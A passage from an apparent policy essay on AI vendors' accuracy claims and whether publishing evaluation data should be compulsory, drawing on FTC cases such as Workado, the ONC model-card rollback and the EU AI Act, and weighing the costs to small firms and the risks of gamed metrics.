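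ONC's reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the burden on developers, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The first reason deserves some weight, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 entries before responding to an alert. But Digital Health Insights says the rule is meant to help healthcare providers understand a tool before they adopt it. The people to ask would therefore be the committees that choose tools, and less than two years is a short time to find out whether their choices improved. Supporters of the rule can't point to strong evidence that it worked either. The widely quoted $1.55 billion saving covers the whole package of changes, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

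| Rule | What the vendor must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| US advertising law | Hold evidence for factual claims | The FTC, if it investigates |
| Workado order | Hold the evidence and keep detailed records | The FTC, on request |
| Texas settlement with Pieces | Define its metrics or use an outside auditor | People who see the advertising, if Pieces chooses to define its metrics |
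| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | State accuracy and metrics in the instructions | The organisation using the system, and often the public |
| US health software rule, ending this winter | Provide 31 source attributes | Users of the certified software |

Medical devices are a partial exception to this pattern, because a regulator reviews evidence before sale and in the United States publishes a summary.

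### How regulators work without data

Where vendors don't have to report results, a regulator learns about a bad product from an injury, a complaint or a journalist. The BBC investigated Evolv's claims and found them false before the FTC acted, and the FTC filed its complaint 25 months after the stabbing. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy from about November 2022 to June 2024, and the order became final 14 months later. Harms that nobody notices may never reach a regulator. Someone who gets a wrong tax deadline from a city chatbot will probably blame the city or themselves rather than the vendor.

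The FTC can demand the evidence behind a vendor's claim. If the vendor has none, the claim is unlawful, and the FTC doesn't have to prove it false. This makes the substantiation rule very useful to a regulator, because the company that made the claim bears the cost of testing it.

The FTC needs test results to show that an accuracy figure is wrong or to tell customers by how much. In the Workado case, it could use results that the Norwegian students had already published. If Workado had built its own model and kept the results private, the agency might still have won by arguing that the claim lacked evidence, but it couldn't have told the public that the tool missed nearly half of AI-written text without commissioning a test or getting the company's data. A case against a vendor with a weak test report is harder still, because the FTC needs experts to explain why the report isn't good enough.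 Getting money can take two rounds of litigation. Without a settlement in the Cox case, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then sue again in federal court (DLA Piper, 2026).

A regulator also can't rank vendors without comparable results for their products. The Workado order, for example, can't be used to judge whether rival detectors that advertise similar figures are better. If 500 vendors make accuracy claims and an agency can investigate 12 a year, investigating them all will take more than 40 years, and most of the products will have changed or disappeared by then. An agency with comparable results on file could start with the vendors whose claims differ most from their evidence. Otherwise, it will tend to pick companies that have attracted complaints, which are often the ones with the most customers.

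### Should publication be compulsory?

The argument for making vendors publish evaluation data is that the market hasn't produced it by itself. Buyers often don't ask for results, contracts can stop customers from releasing their own, and one published test can serve hundreds of buyers. A vendor that obeys advertising law should already have evidence for any figure it advertises, so describing that evidence publicly would cost very little. A rule would cost more if it also required companies to run tests they would otherwise skip.

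Those costs fall most heavily on small firms. A $20,000 test is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $200,000 in sales, and 0.02 percent for one with $100 million. If a rule required a new test after every major update, some small vendors would leave the market or update less often, and buyers would lose products that may have been good. Lawmakers could exempt small firms, but a city chatbot from a five-person company can give wrong answers to as many residents as one from a large company.

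Vendors would also learn to satisfy the rule with flattering numbers. If the rule required only accuracy, a product that misses every rare case could still score well. Requiring sensitivity, specificity and the number of cases would prevent that, but a vendor could still test its product on easy invoices. Setting the test cases centrally would make the results comparable, but the authority would have to write and protect a test set for each kind of product, and vendors would tune their products to it.

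**Readers can also misuse figures that were reported honestly.** EPIC's letter in the Workado case says Epic advertised an accuracy of "76-83%" for its sepsis model, but Epic's figures were AUROCs, which measure how well a model ranks patients. The FTC's press release described a detection rate as an accuracy rate. Since even an expert agency and a specialist advocacy group made these mistakes, a published score needs its definition beside it.

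Out-of-date scores are a more modest problem, since a rule could require a date and version number beside each one.

Given these costs, different claims may call for different rules. A vendor that advertises a performance figure could be required to post the version, the date, the kind and number of test cases, the metric and the name of the tester. The FTC described a slightly less detailed version of this duty in the Workado notice but left it out of the order. A company that was already obeying the law would not need to run any new tests. But a vendor could avoid the requirement by calling its product "remarkably accurate" instead of giving a figure.

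Only a duty to test would close that gap, and its costs are easiest to justify where a wrong answer can seriously hurt someone who didn't choose the product, such as a patient or a benefits applicant. The EU's rule covers roughly those cases. There won't be evidence from it on how much such a duty helps, or how many small vendors it drives out of the market, until some time after December 2027.
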